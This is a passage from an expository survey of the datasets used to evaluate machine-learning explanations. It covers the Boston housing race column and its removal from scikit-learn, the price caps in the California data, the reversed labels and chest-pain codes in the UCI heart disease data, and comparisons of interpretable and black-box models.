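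Suppose a Shapley value credits a B of 10 with lowering a predicted home value by $1,000. The reader cannot tell whether the area is about half Black or nearly three-quarters Black, or what a small rise in the Black share would do, since it would lower B in the first case and raise it in the second. A counterfactual that raises B to 50 is just as unclear, because the Black share could fall to 41% or rise to 85%. The explanation may still be perfectly faithful to the model, which receives only B. Even where B corresponds to a single share, a higher B means a smaller Black share.

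An interpretable model has the same problem. A generalized additive model would fit a curve for B, but converting that curve back into population shares would produce a shape symmetrical around 63% whatever the data, so the plot cannot show whether home values really change direction there.

### The assumption about race

Harrison and Rubinfeld expected home values to fall as the Black share rose from a low level, if white people regarded Black people as undesirable neighbours. They also expected discrimination in the housing market to raise values where the Black share was very high. These expectations give a U-shaped curve, and the formula places its lowest point at a Black share of 63%.

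In the 1978 paper's equation for the logarithm of home values, the squared term (without the factor of 1,000) has a coefficient of 0.36. With everything else equal, homes would be worth about 15% more in a tract with no Black residents, and about 5% more in an entirely Black tract, than in a tract that was 63% Black. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* objects that the 1978 paper gives no basis for the 63% and no evidence that the relationship is a parabola, and adds that later research did not support the assumption. The coefficient is statistically significant, but a simple decline in home values at low Black shares could produce the same result.

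Both scikit-learn and Fairlearn summarize the assumption as a belief that racial self-segregation raised house prices. This is a loose paraphrase, because the 1978 paper refers to white prejudice and market discrimination, not to a preference among Black residents for living apart. Fairlearn makes a stronger point that a study trying to separate the effect of pollution from that of prejudice may need such a column, but a model trained only to predict prices will learn the effects of prejudice and repeat them in its estimates.

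### "Lower status" and the missing census values

The column LSTAT gives the percentage of the population that is "lower status", calculated as the average of the share of adults without some high school education and the share of male workers classified as labourers. Fairlearn argues that this reflects a social idea of class, not an objective fact, and that Harrison and Rubinfeld did not show a relationship with home values. The second criticism goes too far, because in their own figures LSTAT has a correlation of −0.74 with home values, the strongest of the 13 features.

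That correlation is harder to interpret. A tract where 30% of adults lack the schooling and 10% of male workers are labourers has the same LSTAT as a tract with the two figures reversed, so an attribution to LSTAT cannot separate education from occupation. Cheap homes also attract people with low pay, which would make LSTAT partly a result of the prices it helps to predict. Fairlearn also warns that LSTAT can stand in for B if someone deletes B. In the 1978 data, the Black share correlates at only 0.31 with LSTAT, so LSTAT alone would be a weak substitute, but the share also correlates with highway access (0.43) and the tax rate (0.41).

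In June 2019, M Carlisle published an article about trying to undo the formula and recover the original census figures. Fairlearn reports that Carlisle could not match every value of B to the census, and treats this as a sign of serious quality problems. Squaring alone would not explain the failure, because anyone with the census figures can check which of the two possible shares is right. A value that matches neither suggests an error in the table or a difference in the source. Scikit-learn also corrected a wrong crime rate in one row of the table, and RDocumentation's *BostonHousing* lists a corrected version of the whole dataset beside the original.

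### The argument over removal

The first request to drop the Boston dataset from scikit-learn came two years before Carlisle's article. On 6 July 2017, in *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, Reina (2017) asked the library's mailing list to replace Boston with data from Ames, Iowa. Reina called the race column "incredibly racist" and noted that the Ames data had more than five times as many rows.

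Several people replied that nobody can study discrimination without data on race. Holmes asked how social scientists were supposed to research racism otherwise. Violante argued that the 1978 study had to measure the racial make-up of an area to show that race was not a confounder, a hidden cause whose effect could be mistaken for that of pollution. Affluent white families were moving to the suburbs at the time, and they might have been avoiding dirty air, Black neighbours or both. Andreas Mueller added that records of ethnicity make it possible to check automatic decisions for bias, but conceded that this was arguably not what the dataset was for. To Ross, leaving the data out seemed discriminatory in itself, unless the data concretely promoted discrimination.

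Others defended Boston as a teaching aid. Jacob Schreiber wrote that deleting a sensitive column does not stop a model from learning the same bias through other columns, and that students should see this problem in a toy dataset before they encounter it in serious work. Because many tutorials and the automated tests of other software projects relied on Boston, Sebastian Raschka suggested introducing a good alternative first and phasing Boston out gradually.

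Reina answered that scientists who specialize in racism should study it, and that it did not belong in a toy dataset for teaching regression. Nunez-Iglesias saw merit on both sides but rejected tutorials as a reason to keep the dataset, since a tutorial teaches general principles that work with any suitable data. None of scikit-learn's own tutorials mentioned the race column, and the library's description presented it as a natural predictor of house prices. Nunez-Iglesias wondered how a Black student would feel on reading that. Gaël Varoquaux, a leading scikit-learn developer, closed the matter for the time being with "No the Boston data will not go". Varoquaux held that all data about society reveal its inequalities and that removing such data hides problems without fixing them.

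Violante was right about the 1978 study, but the argument supports recording the Black share itself, which B does not do. Reina had described the column as the proportion of Black people, and its defenders argued as if it were. B is ambiguous for exactly those areas where Black residents are numerous, which makes it a poor tool for studying race. The teaching argument works only if teachers notice the column. *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* reports that the documentation of Facet, a toolkit promoted by the Boston Consulting Group, demonstrated its methods on Boston without addressing the issue. The developers corrected the page within a day of a complaint, but they had evidently not noticed the problem before then.

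A complaint on scikit-learn's GitHub page reopened the question in January 2020. By October, volunteers had removed the Boston dataset from the library's examples and tests, and Olivier Grisel asked what to do with the function that loaded it. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, now leaned towards keeping it as a lesson if the program displayed a warning. Lorentzen also wanted to keep it, because removing it would not solve the problem and the variable B was useful for teaching about bias. Adrin Jalali expected most people to ignore a warning and suggested pointing them to a replacement they could copy and paste.

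The developers chose something close to Jalali's plan. *Version 1.0.2*, a scikit-learn changelog, records that version 1.0 deprecated the function. In that version, released in September 2021, the function still worked but displayed a notice that it would be removed. The notice recommended the California and Ames datasets instead, and discouraged any use of Boston except to study or teach ethical issues. The developers removed the function in version 1.2, which du Boisberranger (2022) announced on 8 December 2022 in *scikit-learn 1.2 release*.

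The Boston housing dataset is still easy to get. A popular R package includes it, and Fairlearn offers it with a warning that users can switch off. It is unclear how often explanation papers from 2025 and 2026 use it, though Refaeli and colleagues chose the California housing dataset instead.

### California and Ames

| | Boston | California | Ames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each row describes | a census tract | a census block group | one property |
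| Rows | 506 | 20,640 | 2,930 |
| Columns | 13 features and the label | 8 features and the label | 82, including the price and two identifiers |
| Date | 1970 | 1990 | sales from 2006 to 2010 |
| Label | median home value | median home value | sale price |
| Highest possible label | $50,000 | $500,000 | no known cap |

Each row of the California dataset, like each row of Boston, describes an area rather than a house. The area is a block group, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, so an explanation accounts for its median house value and not for the price of a home. Inria's *The California housing dataset* also notes that the table divides rooms by households, so a holiday resort with many empty houses can appear to have enormous homes. The highest figure is about 142 rooms per household. When an explanation credits "average rooms" in such a place, the feature reflects vacant houses rather than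 large ones.

Median income is a strong predictor of home values in California. *california housing prices dataset* reports a correlation of about 0.688. But income describes the residents rather than the buildings, so a homeowner cannot act on a counterfactual in which the residents earn more.

Two of the eight columns in the California housing dataset are latitude and longitude. The expensive areas lie along the coast, which runs diagonally, so neither coordinate is very informative without the other, but an attribution method still gives each a separate score. Methods that change one column at a time can also create locations outside California. San Diego's latitude combined with San Francisco's longitude is a point in the Pacific Ocean, and the reverse combination is in Nevada. The training data contains no homes in either place, but the model's predictions there can influence the explanation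 of a real district.

Fairlearn expects the two replacements to avoid the harms it associates with Boston. California has no race column, but its coordinates identify an area precisely. Reina mentioned in the 2017 debate that American credit scorers avoid using even the neighbourhood, because it can reveal race. A model trained on California could likewise pick up racial patterns from the coordinates, and the explanation would attribute them to latitude and longitude.

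Housing age is another column that partly measures location. In the Boston data, the share of owner-occupied homes built before 1940 has a correlation of −0.78 with distance to jobs, so areas with older housing are mostly central. Harrison and Rubinfeld found no significant effect of age on home values, probably because many of Boston's old homes were of high quality. The California data give the median age of the houses in a block group, which may also partly measure location. Both datasets are also old, so people in an experiment who judge by today's prices would find almost any prediction based on 1970 or 1990 prices too low.

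Ames is the better choice for explaining the price of a particular home, which is also the task of commercial valuation models and of an experiment that used New York apartments. *Ames Housing Data Set* describes how De Cock built the dataset from the records of the city's property-tax assessor. The columns cover each property in detail, and according to *Ames Iowa*, researchers can use a parcel number to look up the property on the city's website. They can then compare an explanation with the actual home, which few other testbeds allow.

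Ames has a weakness similar to that of the capital gains column in Adult. *Ames Housing Data* says that a version for the programming language R leaves out several quality ratings because they "appear to be outcomes rather than predictors". If an assessor's rating of a house reflects what it would sell for, then an explanation that attributes the price to the rating is nearly circular. Ames is also a single city in Iowa, so a finding there may not hold in Boston or Los Angeles.

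### How a price cap distorts an explanation

The Boston and California datasets both cap the highest home values. Delve's *The Boston Housing Dataset* (1996), a page from a University of Toronto benchmark collection, notes that 16 Boston tracts have a median of exactly $50,000, while only 15 fall between $40,000 and $50,000. This suggests that $50,000 means "$50,000 or more", although Harrison and Rubinfeld mention no cap. Ohio State University's *Econ 641 W10 Exercise 9* attributes the cap to confidentiality. In the California dataset, any median above $500,000 is recorded as $500,000.

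An invented California district shows the effect. An ordinary inland district has a median home value of $200,000. High incomes would add $250,000 to that and a coastal location another $250,000, so a rich district on the coast is really worth $700,000. The table records $500,000, and a model that has learned the table perfectly predicts the same. The Shapley calculation then goes as follows:

| Order in which the features appear | High income adds | Coast adds |
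|---|---|---|
| Income, then coast | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Coast, then income | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Correct value without the cap | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Each feature loses $100,000 of its real contribution. The two features also seem to interact, since the coast adds $250,000 to an ordinary district but only $50,000 to a rich one. A researcher might mistake this for a fact about the housing market. Counterfactuals are also affected, because the district's real value could fall by $200,000 before the prediction changed. Small changes to any feature would therefore appear to have no effect, and LIME, which relies on small changes, could assign no importance to any of the district's features.

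A faithfulness score would not detect any of this, because the explanation describes the model correctly, and average results may hardly show it either. In the Ohio State exercise, a regression that allows for the cap strengthens the pollution coefficient in Boston by only a few per cent. The cap mainly distorts results for the most expensive areas, which a researcher may well pick as examples because their predictions stand out. Dropping the capped rows avoids the false values but leaves the explanation method untested on expensive homes.

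## The UCI heart disease dataset: 303 patients and a reversed label

The UCI heart disease dataset contains hospital records from the 1980s. Its label is whether an X-ray examination found a badly narrowed coronary artery, one of the vessels that supply the heart muscle. The records come from Cleveland, Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, California, and the original files have 76 columns. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Heart Disease* (1988) page, published experiments use only 14 of those columns (13 features and the label), and machine learning researchers have used only the Cleveland file. Most papers that use the dataset therefore cover 303 patients from one American clinic.

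Researchers who study explanations favor this dataset because its features are meaningful to medical staff. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) chose it in October partly for its "established interpretations". A month later, Pattabhi (2026), in *Typical Angina, Reversed*, showed that the official documentation lists the four types of chest pain in the wrong order. A popular copy of the data also reverses the label.

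### Patients already under investigation

*International application of a new probability algorithm* (Detrano, Janosi and colleagues, 1989) used the Cleveland records to build a formula for the probability of coronary disease. All 303 patients were undergoing angiography, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. A patient counts as diseased if any major vessel has lost more than half its diameter. The file records the result as a grade from 0 to 4, and researchers usually merge grades 1 to 4 into "disease". By that definition, 139 of the patients (46%) had the disease.

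Angiography is invasive, so doctors order it for people whose symptoms or earlier tests look suspicious. Disease is much more common among these patients than among the public, so a positive prediction is more likely to be right for them. Suppose a model detects 80% of people with the disease and correctly clears 85% of people without it. In the Cleveland data, where 46% of patients have the disease, about 82% of its positive results would be right. In a screening programme where 5% of people had the disease, about 22% of its positive results would be right.

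Referral can also distort the relationships between features and disease. In Cleveland, 30% of the patients with no chest pain had the disease, compared with 18% of those whose pain did not resemble angina, the pain caused by reduced blood flow to the heart. Pattabhi suggests that doctors probably sent people without pain for angiography only when something else had worried them. A model trained on this table may learn that having no pain indicates a higher risk than having pain unlike angina. The groups are small, and although the pattern holds for these patients, it would be a poor guide to risk in anyone else.

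Detrano and colleagues tested the Cleveland formula on patients undergoing angiography elsewhere:

| Place | Patients | Had the disease | Average error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 425 | 38% | 10% too high |
| Long Beach | 200 | 75% | 5% too high |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 84% | 7% too low |

They concluded that such formulas are reliable and useful for patients with chest pain in places where the disease is neither rare nor nearly universal. Most later papers that call their task "heart disease prediction" use only the Cleveland file, so few of them have evidence for a claim even that broad.

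### Diagnosis and future risk

The label describes a patient's arteries on the day of the angiogram. The table contains no follow-up data, so it doesn't record who later had a heart attack. A model trained to predict this label estimates what an angiogram would show now, whereas the risk scores doctors use estimate the chance of illness over the coming years.

*Machine Learning for Coronary Heart Disease Prediction* compares the two tasks. Its models had only modest success in predicting ten-year risk in the Framingham data and did better on Cleveland, though the paper urges caution because the Cleveland test set was small. The features probably account for part of the difference. Seven of the 13 are results of cardiac tests:

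- A resting electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, supplies one.
- An exercise test supplies four: the maximum heart rate, whether exertion caused angina, and two measurements of a part of the trace called the ST segment, which can shift when the heart muscle lacks blood.
- A thallium scan, which uses a radioactive tracer to follow blood flow, supplies one.
- Fluoroscopy, a moving X-ray, supplies the number of major vessels with visible calcium.

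A screening programme would have data on people's age, sex, blood pressure and symptoms, and perhaps their cholesterol and blood sugar. It would not have their thallium scans. The scan is a legitimate input when a cardiologist decides whether to order an angiogram, but a model that relies on it cannot be used to choose whom to invite for a first check-up.

Health surveys can have a worse version of this problem. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) traced the high scores on a popular American survey dataset to two features that people acquire only after a diagnosis.

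### One man in two files

The first patient in the Cleveland file is a 63-year-old man with a blood pressure of 145, a cholesterol level of 233 and a maximum heart rate of 150. In a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, which keeps UCI's codes, his chest pain is type 1 and his outcome is 0, meaning no disease. The same man is in the first row of a file that Burleigh analysed in an online notebook. That file comes from Kaggle, another data-sharing site, and lists his chest pain as type 3 and his outcome as 1.

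The man had neither chest pain nor diseased arteries. UCI's documentation defines type 1 as typical angina, which is pain behind the breastbone that exertion brings on and rest relieves, so anyone who trusts it will conclude that he had typical angina and healthy arteries. Kaggle users usually take an outcome of 1 to mean disease, and some data dictionaries define type 3 as "asymptomatic", so Kaggle users who rely on those will conclude that he had diseased arteries and no pain.

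Simmons (2021), in *Investigating Heart Disease Datasets and Building Predictive Models*, became suspicious of the Kaggle file because its younger patients seemed sicker. In that file, 70% of patients without angina during exercise had an outcome of 1, compared with 23% of those who had it. The Cleveland file showed the opposite pattern. Simmons used a third dataset, Statlog, to decide between the two, but it consists of 270 of the same Cleveland patients, so it was not independent evidence.

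Pattabhi did a better check by comparing UCI's outcome grades with an earlier study of the Cleveland patients, led by Detrano and published in 1986. That study reported how many patients had disease in one, two or three vessels or in the left main artery. UCI's grades match those four numbers exactly, so UCI's outcomes are right and Kaggle's are reversed. Simmons noted that by March 2021 people had downloaded the Kaggle file 198,520 times and published 1,567 notebooks about it.

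UCI's own documentation lists the chest pain labels in the wrong order. The 1986 study numbered chest pain from 1 for typical angina to 4 for no pain. In its regression on age, sex and pain, each step up the scale had a coefficient of −1.10, so disease became less likely as the pain became less typical. Pattabhi fitted the same regression to the UCI file and got +1.10 with the codes as they stand and −1.10 after reversing their order. Reversing UCI's labels also makes them match 15 of the 16 percentages that the 1986 study published for pain type by sex and disease, while the documented labels match none.

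The other hospitals' raw records support the same conclusion. They list separately whether each patient's pain was behind the breastbone, came on with exertion and eased with rest. In Long Beach, 126 of the 131 patients whose code supposedly means "asymptomatic" had all three features, and all eight with the code for "typical angina" had none. Cleveland's raw file lacks these details, so the evidence for Cleveland comes from the 1986 study, but the match is close enough to leave little doubt. The mistake was made by March 1990 at the latest, because another version of the file from that month has the wrong labels written out as words.

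The Kaggle file renumbers the types as well. It swaps the two end codes and leaves the middle two in order:

| Kaggle code | UCI code | UCI's documentation | Correct meaning | Cleveland patients | Had the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | asymptomatic | typical angina | 144 | 73% |
| 1 | 2 | atypical angina | non-anginal pain | 50 | 18% |
| 2 | 3 | non-anginal pain | atypical angina | 86 | 21% |
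| 3 | 1 | typical angina | no chest pain | 23 | 30% |

A dictionary that defines Kaggle's 3 as "asymptomatic" therefore describes the 63-year-old man correctly, though the usual definitions of 1 and 2 are swapped. Some authors seem unsure which numbering their data uses. *A hybrid approach with metaheuristic optimization and random forest* codes asymptomatic patients as 3 in one column of its data dictionary and 4 in the next.

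### How the errors change an explanation

A very simple model is enough to show the effect. Suppose it uses only chest pain, and predicts for each patient the share of that pain group who had the disease. With one feature, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average for all patients. For the 63-year-old man it is

$$0.304 - 0.459 = -0.155$$

If the outcome column is reversed, the model predicts the share without the disease instead, and the value becomes

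$$0.696 - 0.541 = +0.155$$

The size is the same and the sign is opposite. The wording then depends on which dictionary the analyst consults:

| Outcome column | Name for the man's chest pain | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|---|
| correct | no chest pain | Having no chest pain lowers his chance of disease by 15.5 points. |
| correct | typical angina | Typical angina lowers his chance of disease by 15.5 points. |
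| reversed | no chest pain | Having no chest pain raises his chance of disease by 15.5 points. |
| reversed | typical angina | Typical angina raises his chance of disease by 15.5 points. |

Only the first explanation is correct. The last is wrong about both the man's symptoms and his arteries, but a cardiologist might well approve it because it agrees with medical textbooks.

The model's accuracy is 76% in all four cases. With the correct outcomes, it predicts disease for everyone with typical angina and for nobody else, which is right for 230 of the 303 patients. Reversing the outcome column also reverses the predictions, so the model is right for the same 230. Renaming the pain types changes none of the numbers. As with the capped house prices, a faithfulness score would not reveal the problem.

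The same happens in larger models. A logistic regression adds up contributions on the log-odds scale, and

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so reversing the outcome changes the sign of every feature's contribution. When Pattabhi corrected only the names of the pain types, logistic regression made identical predictions, and the scores of more complex models barely moved.

Language models are an exception because they read the names. Pattabhi gave three small language models a description in words of each patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and asked whether the patient had coronary disease. Pattabhi scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5. One model scored 0.458 with UCI's documented names and 0.789 with the corrected ones. When the description included all 13 features,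 correcting the names made much less difference.

### Papers that explained the errors

Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, almost certainly used a file with reversed outcomes. They describe it as a cleaned version of the Cleveland data with 165 cases of heart disease, but only 139 Cleveland patients had the disease. Burleigh found 165 patients with an outcome of 1 in the Kaggle file before correcting it. In Mohiuddin's data, heart disease has a correlation of −0.44 with angina during exercise and +0.42 with maximum heart rate, both the opposite of what a cardiologist would expect.

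This mistake doesn't affect accuracy or AUC, but it does affect other scores. The paper reports that its best model detected 89.1% of patients with heart disease and correctly cleared 78.8% of the rest. Correcting the labels swaps these figures, so the model detected only 78.8% of patients with the disease. It missed about 21% of them, nearly twice as many as the paper implies. A doctor worried about missed diagnoses would care more about this than about the accuracy.

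In *Explainable AI meets Healthcare* (2020), Dave, Naik and colleagues used a different Kaggle copy, in which the outcomes are correct and type 3 is UCI's type 4, or typical angina. They followed the documentation and took type 3 to mean no symptoms. When SHAP showed that type 3 pushed one patient's prediction towards disease, they wrote that this "may seem counterintuitive", but that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". SHAP had described the model correctly, and typical angina is the most worrying type. The explanation was wrong because they misread type 3 and then found a medical reason for the result.

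They have similar trouble interpreting the fluoroscopy column. When describing the data, they say that visible vessels are unblocked, so a count of three would be ideal. A few pages later, they take a count of zero as proof that no vessel is blocked.

To find out how common such mistakes are, Pattabhi randomly sampled 150 search results for papers that applied SHAP to these data and mentioned asymptomatic chest pain. Of the 124 readable papers, 32 stated whether a named type of pain raised or lowered the risk, and 25 of those got the direction wrong. The documentation error accounted for 22 of the 25, and nine of those 22 gave a clinical reason for the backwards result. None of the 124 papers mentioned the error, including one devoted to flaws in the dataset. Two of the seven papers that gave the right direction apparently did so only because a reversed outcome cancelled out a wrong name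 for the type of pain.

The proportion may be lower in the wider literature, since the search required the word "asymptomatic". Pattabhi also judged all the papers alone. But the result is a serious problem for anyone who validates explanations by checking whether they agree with medical knowledge, because authors found ways to make a false finding agree with it. Burleigh, by contrast, noticed that several correlations contradicted common knowledge, checked Kaggle's discussion forum and reversed the outcome column. However, Burleigh's notebook calls type 0 "asymptomatic", so it still links heart disease with a lack of symptoms.

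These mistakes could be corrected because the Cleveland data have a known origin and a published study to compare them with. Not all medical datasets do. An audit in *BMC Medicine*, *evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), examined two public datasets, on stroke and diabetes, whose authenticity nobody could verify. It found 125 studies that had built prediction models from them, and evidence that three of the models had reached clinical practice.

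### Copies of the same patients

Some versions of the dataset repeat patients. A Kaggle copy with 1,025 rows contains only 302 different patients, so each appears more than three times on average. People have downloaded this copy about 386,000 times.

Repeated rows undermine the usual way of testing a model, which is to hide some rows during training and see how well the model predicts them. Suppose 20% of the rows are picked at random as the test set, and one of a patient's three identical rows is among them. The chance that the other two are also in the test set is about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. The other 96% of the time, at least one copy is in the training data along with the answer, a problem researchers call leakage. For a patient with four rows, the figure is over 99%. A program that looked up each test patient among the training rows would get nearly all of them right without learning anything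 about heart disease.

Merging datasets can cause the same problem. All 270 Statlog patients are also in the Cleveland file, so a table that combines the two contains them twice unless someone removes the copies. *Feature elimination and stacking framework for accurate heart disease detection* used the Cleveland data and a combined Statlog, Cleveland and Hungarian dataset. Good results on both would not be independent confirmation, because the second dataset includes the patients in the first.

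The data and the model determine how much duplicates inflate a score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured the effect on eight tables, none of them about heart disease. Duplicates raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on average, and their effect on AUC ranged from zero to nearly five points. The effect on the 1,025-row file could be much larger, because almost every test patient has a copy in the training data.

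Mohiuddin and colleagues found one pair of identical rows among their 303 and could not tell whether these were one patient or two. Removing one of the rows hardly changed their leading models' results. The duplicate is more likely a copying error than a second patient, because Simmons counted 207 men and 96 women in the Kaggle file but 206 men and 97 women in the original.

Leakage also affects explanations. A researcher who picks the model with the best score on the 1,025-row file will tend to pick one that memorizes patients, and its feature attributions may largely reflect which features help it match a row to a copy in the training data.

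### How much 61 test patients can show

Burleigh trained a logistic regression on about 80% of the Kaggle file and tested it on the remaining 61 patients. It was right about 46 of them, an accuracy of 75.4%. If those 61 are a random sample of similar patients, the standard error of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.754 \times 0.246}{61}} \approx 0.055$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 65% to 86%. Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples, gives 63% to 84%. Each patient accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy, so an improvement from 84% to 87% on a test set of this size means that two more patients were classified correctly.

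The interval is wider for the patients who matter most, those with the disease. The model found 18 of the 28 in Burleigh's test set, or 64%, and by Wilson's formula the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 79%. There is also no sign that the model learned much from columns other than chest pain, since the rule that uses only chest pain was right for 76% of the patients in the whole table.

Mohiuddin and colleagues divided their patients into five groups and tested each model on one group at a time. They repeated this with five different divisions, for 25 test sets of about 61 patients each. Their best model averaged 84.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points between test sets. The formula above also gives 4.7 points for 84.4% accuracy on 61 patients.

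Model rankings are just as unstable. A neural network that had the highest AUC on a single test set in an earlier version of the study came eleventh out of 12 when the researchers averaged over all 25 test sets. Repeated testing is a clear improvement, but it reuses the same 303 people. Measuring an accuracy of 85% to within three percentage points would take about 540 test patients, more than the Cleveland file contains. That calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble those in Cleveland, but Detrano and colleagues had already found errors of 5% to 10% at other hospitals.

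### What a clinician could learn from a feature ranking

Mohiuddin and colleagues ranked the features by shuffling one column at a time in the test data and measuring how far the AUC fell. The larger the fall, the more the model depended on that column. Shuffling the number of vessels with visible calcium lowered the AUC by 0.057, the thallium result by 0.044 and the type of chest pain by 0.035. Shuffling cholesterol, resting blood pressure or fasting blood sugar made little consistent difference. The reversed label does not affect this ranking, because the ranking measures how much the model depends on a feature and not whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction.

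A cardiologist could reasonably conclude from this that, among patients already due to have an angiogram, tests of the heart itself reveal more about narrowed arteries than a cholesterol reading does. That is not very surprising. The order of the top three is less certain, because each figure varied by 0.023 to 0.030 between test sets, more than the gaps between them. The ranking also depends on which columns the researcher keeps. After Simmons deleted the calcium and thallium columns, maximum heart rate, ST depression and chest pain stood out in the final model.

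The ranking does not show that cholesterol is harmless. Cholesterol may help narrow arteries over decades and still be a poor guide to which of two referred patients has a blockage today, especially if some have already changed their diet or started treatment. The ranking also cannot show whether lowering a patient's cholesterol would help, because the table records no treatments or later outcomes. Dave and colleagues nevertheless attach advice to many columns in their description of the data, such as "proper exercise" for patients with a low maximum heart rate.

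Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for angina and high blood pressure, lower a patient's maximum heart rate. The original 76 columns record whether the patient was taking them during the exercise test, as well as smoking and family history, but the standard 14-column version omits all three. When an explanation gives weight to a low maximum heart rate, a clinician therefore cannot tell whether that rate reflects a failing heart, poor fitness or beta blockers.

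## Comparing interpretable models with black boxes on small tables

If a readable model predicted heart disease as well as a black box, nobody would need a post-hoc explanation of the black box. Researchers check this by training both kinds of model on the same table and comparing their accuracy. Similar accuracy may mean that the black box's extra complexity doesn't help with the task, or only that the table is too small to reveal a difference.

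### Rudin's argument and the reply

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for consequential decisions instead of explaining black boxes. One of her reasons was that a simpler explanation cannot be completely faithful to the black box. An explanation that matched the black box on every input would be equivalent to it, so a simpler one must be wrong on some inputs, and its reader cannot tell which.

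Rudin also held that complex models rarely predict much better than simple ones when a table's features are meaningful and carefully prepared. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS risk score. Rudin expected readable models to improve faster, because people can see the models' mistakes and correct the data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, calls it almost magical that simple, accurate models exist for so many real datasets.

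The claim about accuracy matters in practice because, if the black box were far more accurate, a hospital would have to weigh the extra diagnoses a readable model would miss against the benefits of doctors being able to read it. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) agreed that a readable model is preferable when it is equally accurate, but thought that allowing only such models is often a severe limitation.

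A near-tie on the heart disease table cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose a black box is 3 percentage points more accurate than a readable model, and the two give different predictions for 10% of patients. A study would need about 870 test patients for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, but the whole Cleveland file has only 303. The standard version also leaves out most of the original columns, where a flexible model might have found additional patterns.

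### How an explainable boosting machine learns its curves

The readable model in most of these comparisons is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the additive model with one curve per feature. Additive models are more accurate than linear ones because their curves can take any shape, as *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) explains, and they stay readable because the features do not interact. An EBM relaxes the second condition slightly by allowing some pairs. Training goes as follows:

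1. The program divides each feature's range into narrow bins and starts by predicting the average for every row.
2. It takes one feature and fits a tiny decision tree to the remaining errors, using that feature alone.
3. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's curve, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature.
4. It cycles through the features, often thousands of times, until its predictions for a held-back set of rows stop improving.
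5. It then freezes the curves, looks for pairs of features that account for some of the remaining error, and fits a surface to each chosen pair.

In an invented example, the program starts by predicting $200,000 for every house. The fifth of houses with three or more bathrooms sell for $40,000 more than that on average, and the rest for $10,000 less. If the program adds 1% of each correction, the bathroom curve rises by $400 for the first group and falls by $100 for the second. The program then adjusts the curve for every other feature before returning to bathrooms. Because large houses tend to have more bathrooms, these small steps split the credit between size and bathrooms, whereas full corrections would give most of it to whichever came first. The split results from the training method and does not show which of the two features buyers pay for.

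Each of these trees uses only one feature, so the program can merge all of a feature's trees into a single curve. The curves, any pair surfaces and the starting value account for the model's whole output, which is why *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) calls an EBM's explanations exact. An EBM trained on the reversed heart disease labels would have every curve upside down, but its explanations would be equally exact.

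Boosted trees, such as those made by LightGBM and XGBoost, also add up many small corrections, but each tree can use any combination of features. One branch might test a district's income, then its latitude, then the age of its houses, so nobody can assign the result to a single feature. This lets boosted trees learn patterns that involve three or more features, such as old houses being worth more only in rich districts on the coast. An EBM limited to pairs of features cannot fully represent that pattern.

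### Results across many tables

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables. They tuned all of them extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This is a modest claim, since it would still hold if black boxes were more accurate most of the time.

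In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) considered that evidence strong but too narrow, and tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tables. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no labels, no method was consistently ahead. The study compares readable methods only with one another, so it cannot show what a user gives up by avoiding black boxes. Its tables also have no missing values, because the researchers deleted columns with many gaps and then every row that still had one. They discarded any table that would have lost more than half its rows or columns.

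The public ranking TabArena compares both kinds of model. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets to build it and kept 51. They rejected the Boston housing data on ethical grounds. They also rejected any table with fewer than 500 training rows, which rules out the Cleveland heart data. Adult is not among the 51 either, but California housing is, under the name "houses". They noticed that many of the tiny tables in earlier benchmarks seemed to come from textbooks and tutorials.

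TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system borrowed from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the share of tables on which model A should beat model B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In the October 2026 ranking, which *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, a tuned EBM has a rating of 1,254 and tuned LightGBM has 1,411. LightGBM should therefore win on about 71% of tables. Its expected share of wins is 66% when the label is a category and 89% when it is a number, though the second figure is uncertain because it comes from only 13 tables. EBMs fall further behind boosted trees when predicting numbers, even though they led the readable methods at that task in Billa and colleagues' study.

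Elo counts wins and ignores their size. TabArena's other main measure is how much lower the best method's error is than a given model's, averaged over the tables:

| Model | Labels that are categories (38 tables) | Labels that are numbers (13 tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 32.1% | 38.7% |
| EBM | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| LightGBM | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 5.7% | 0.7% |
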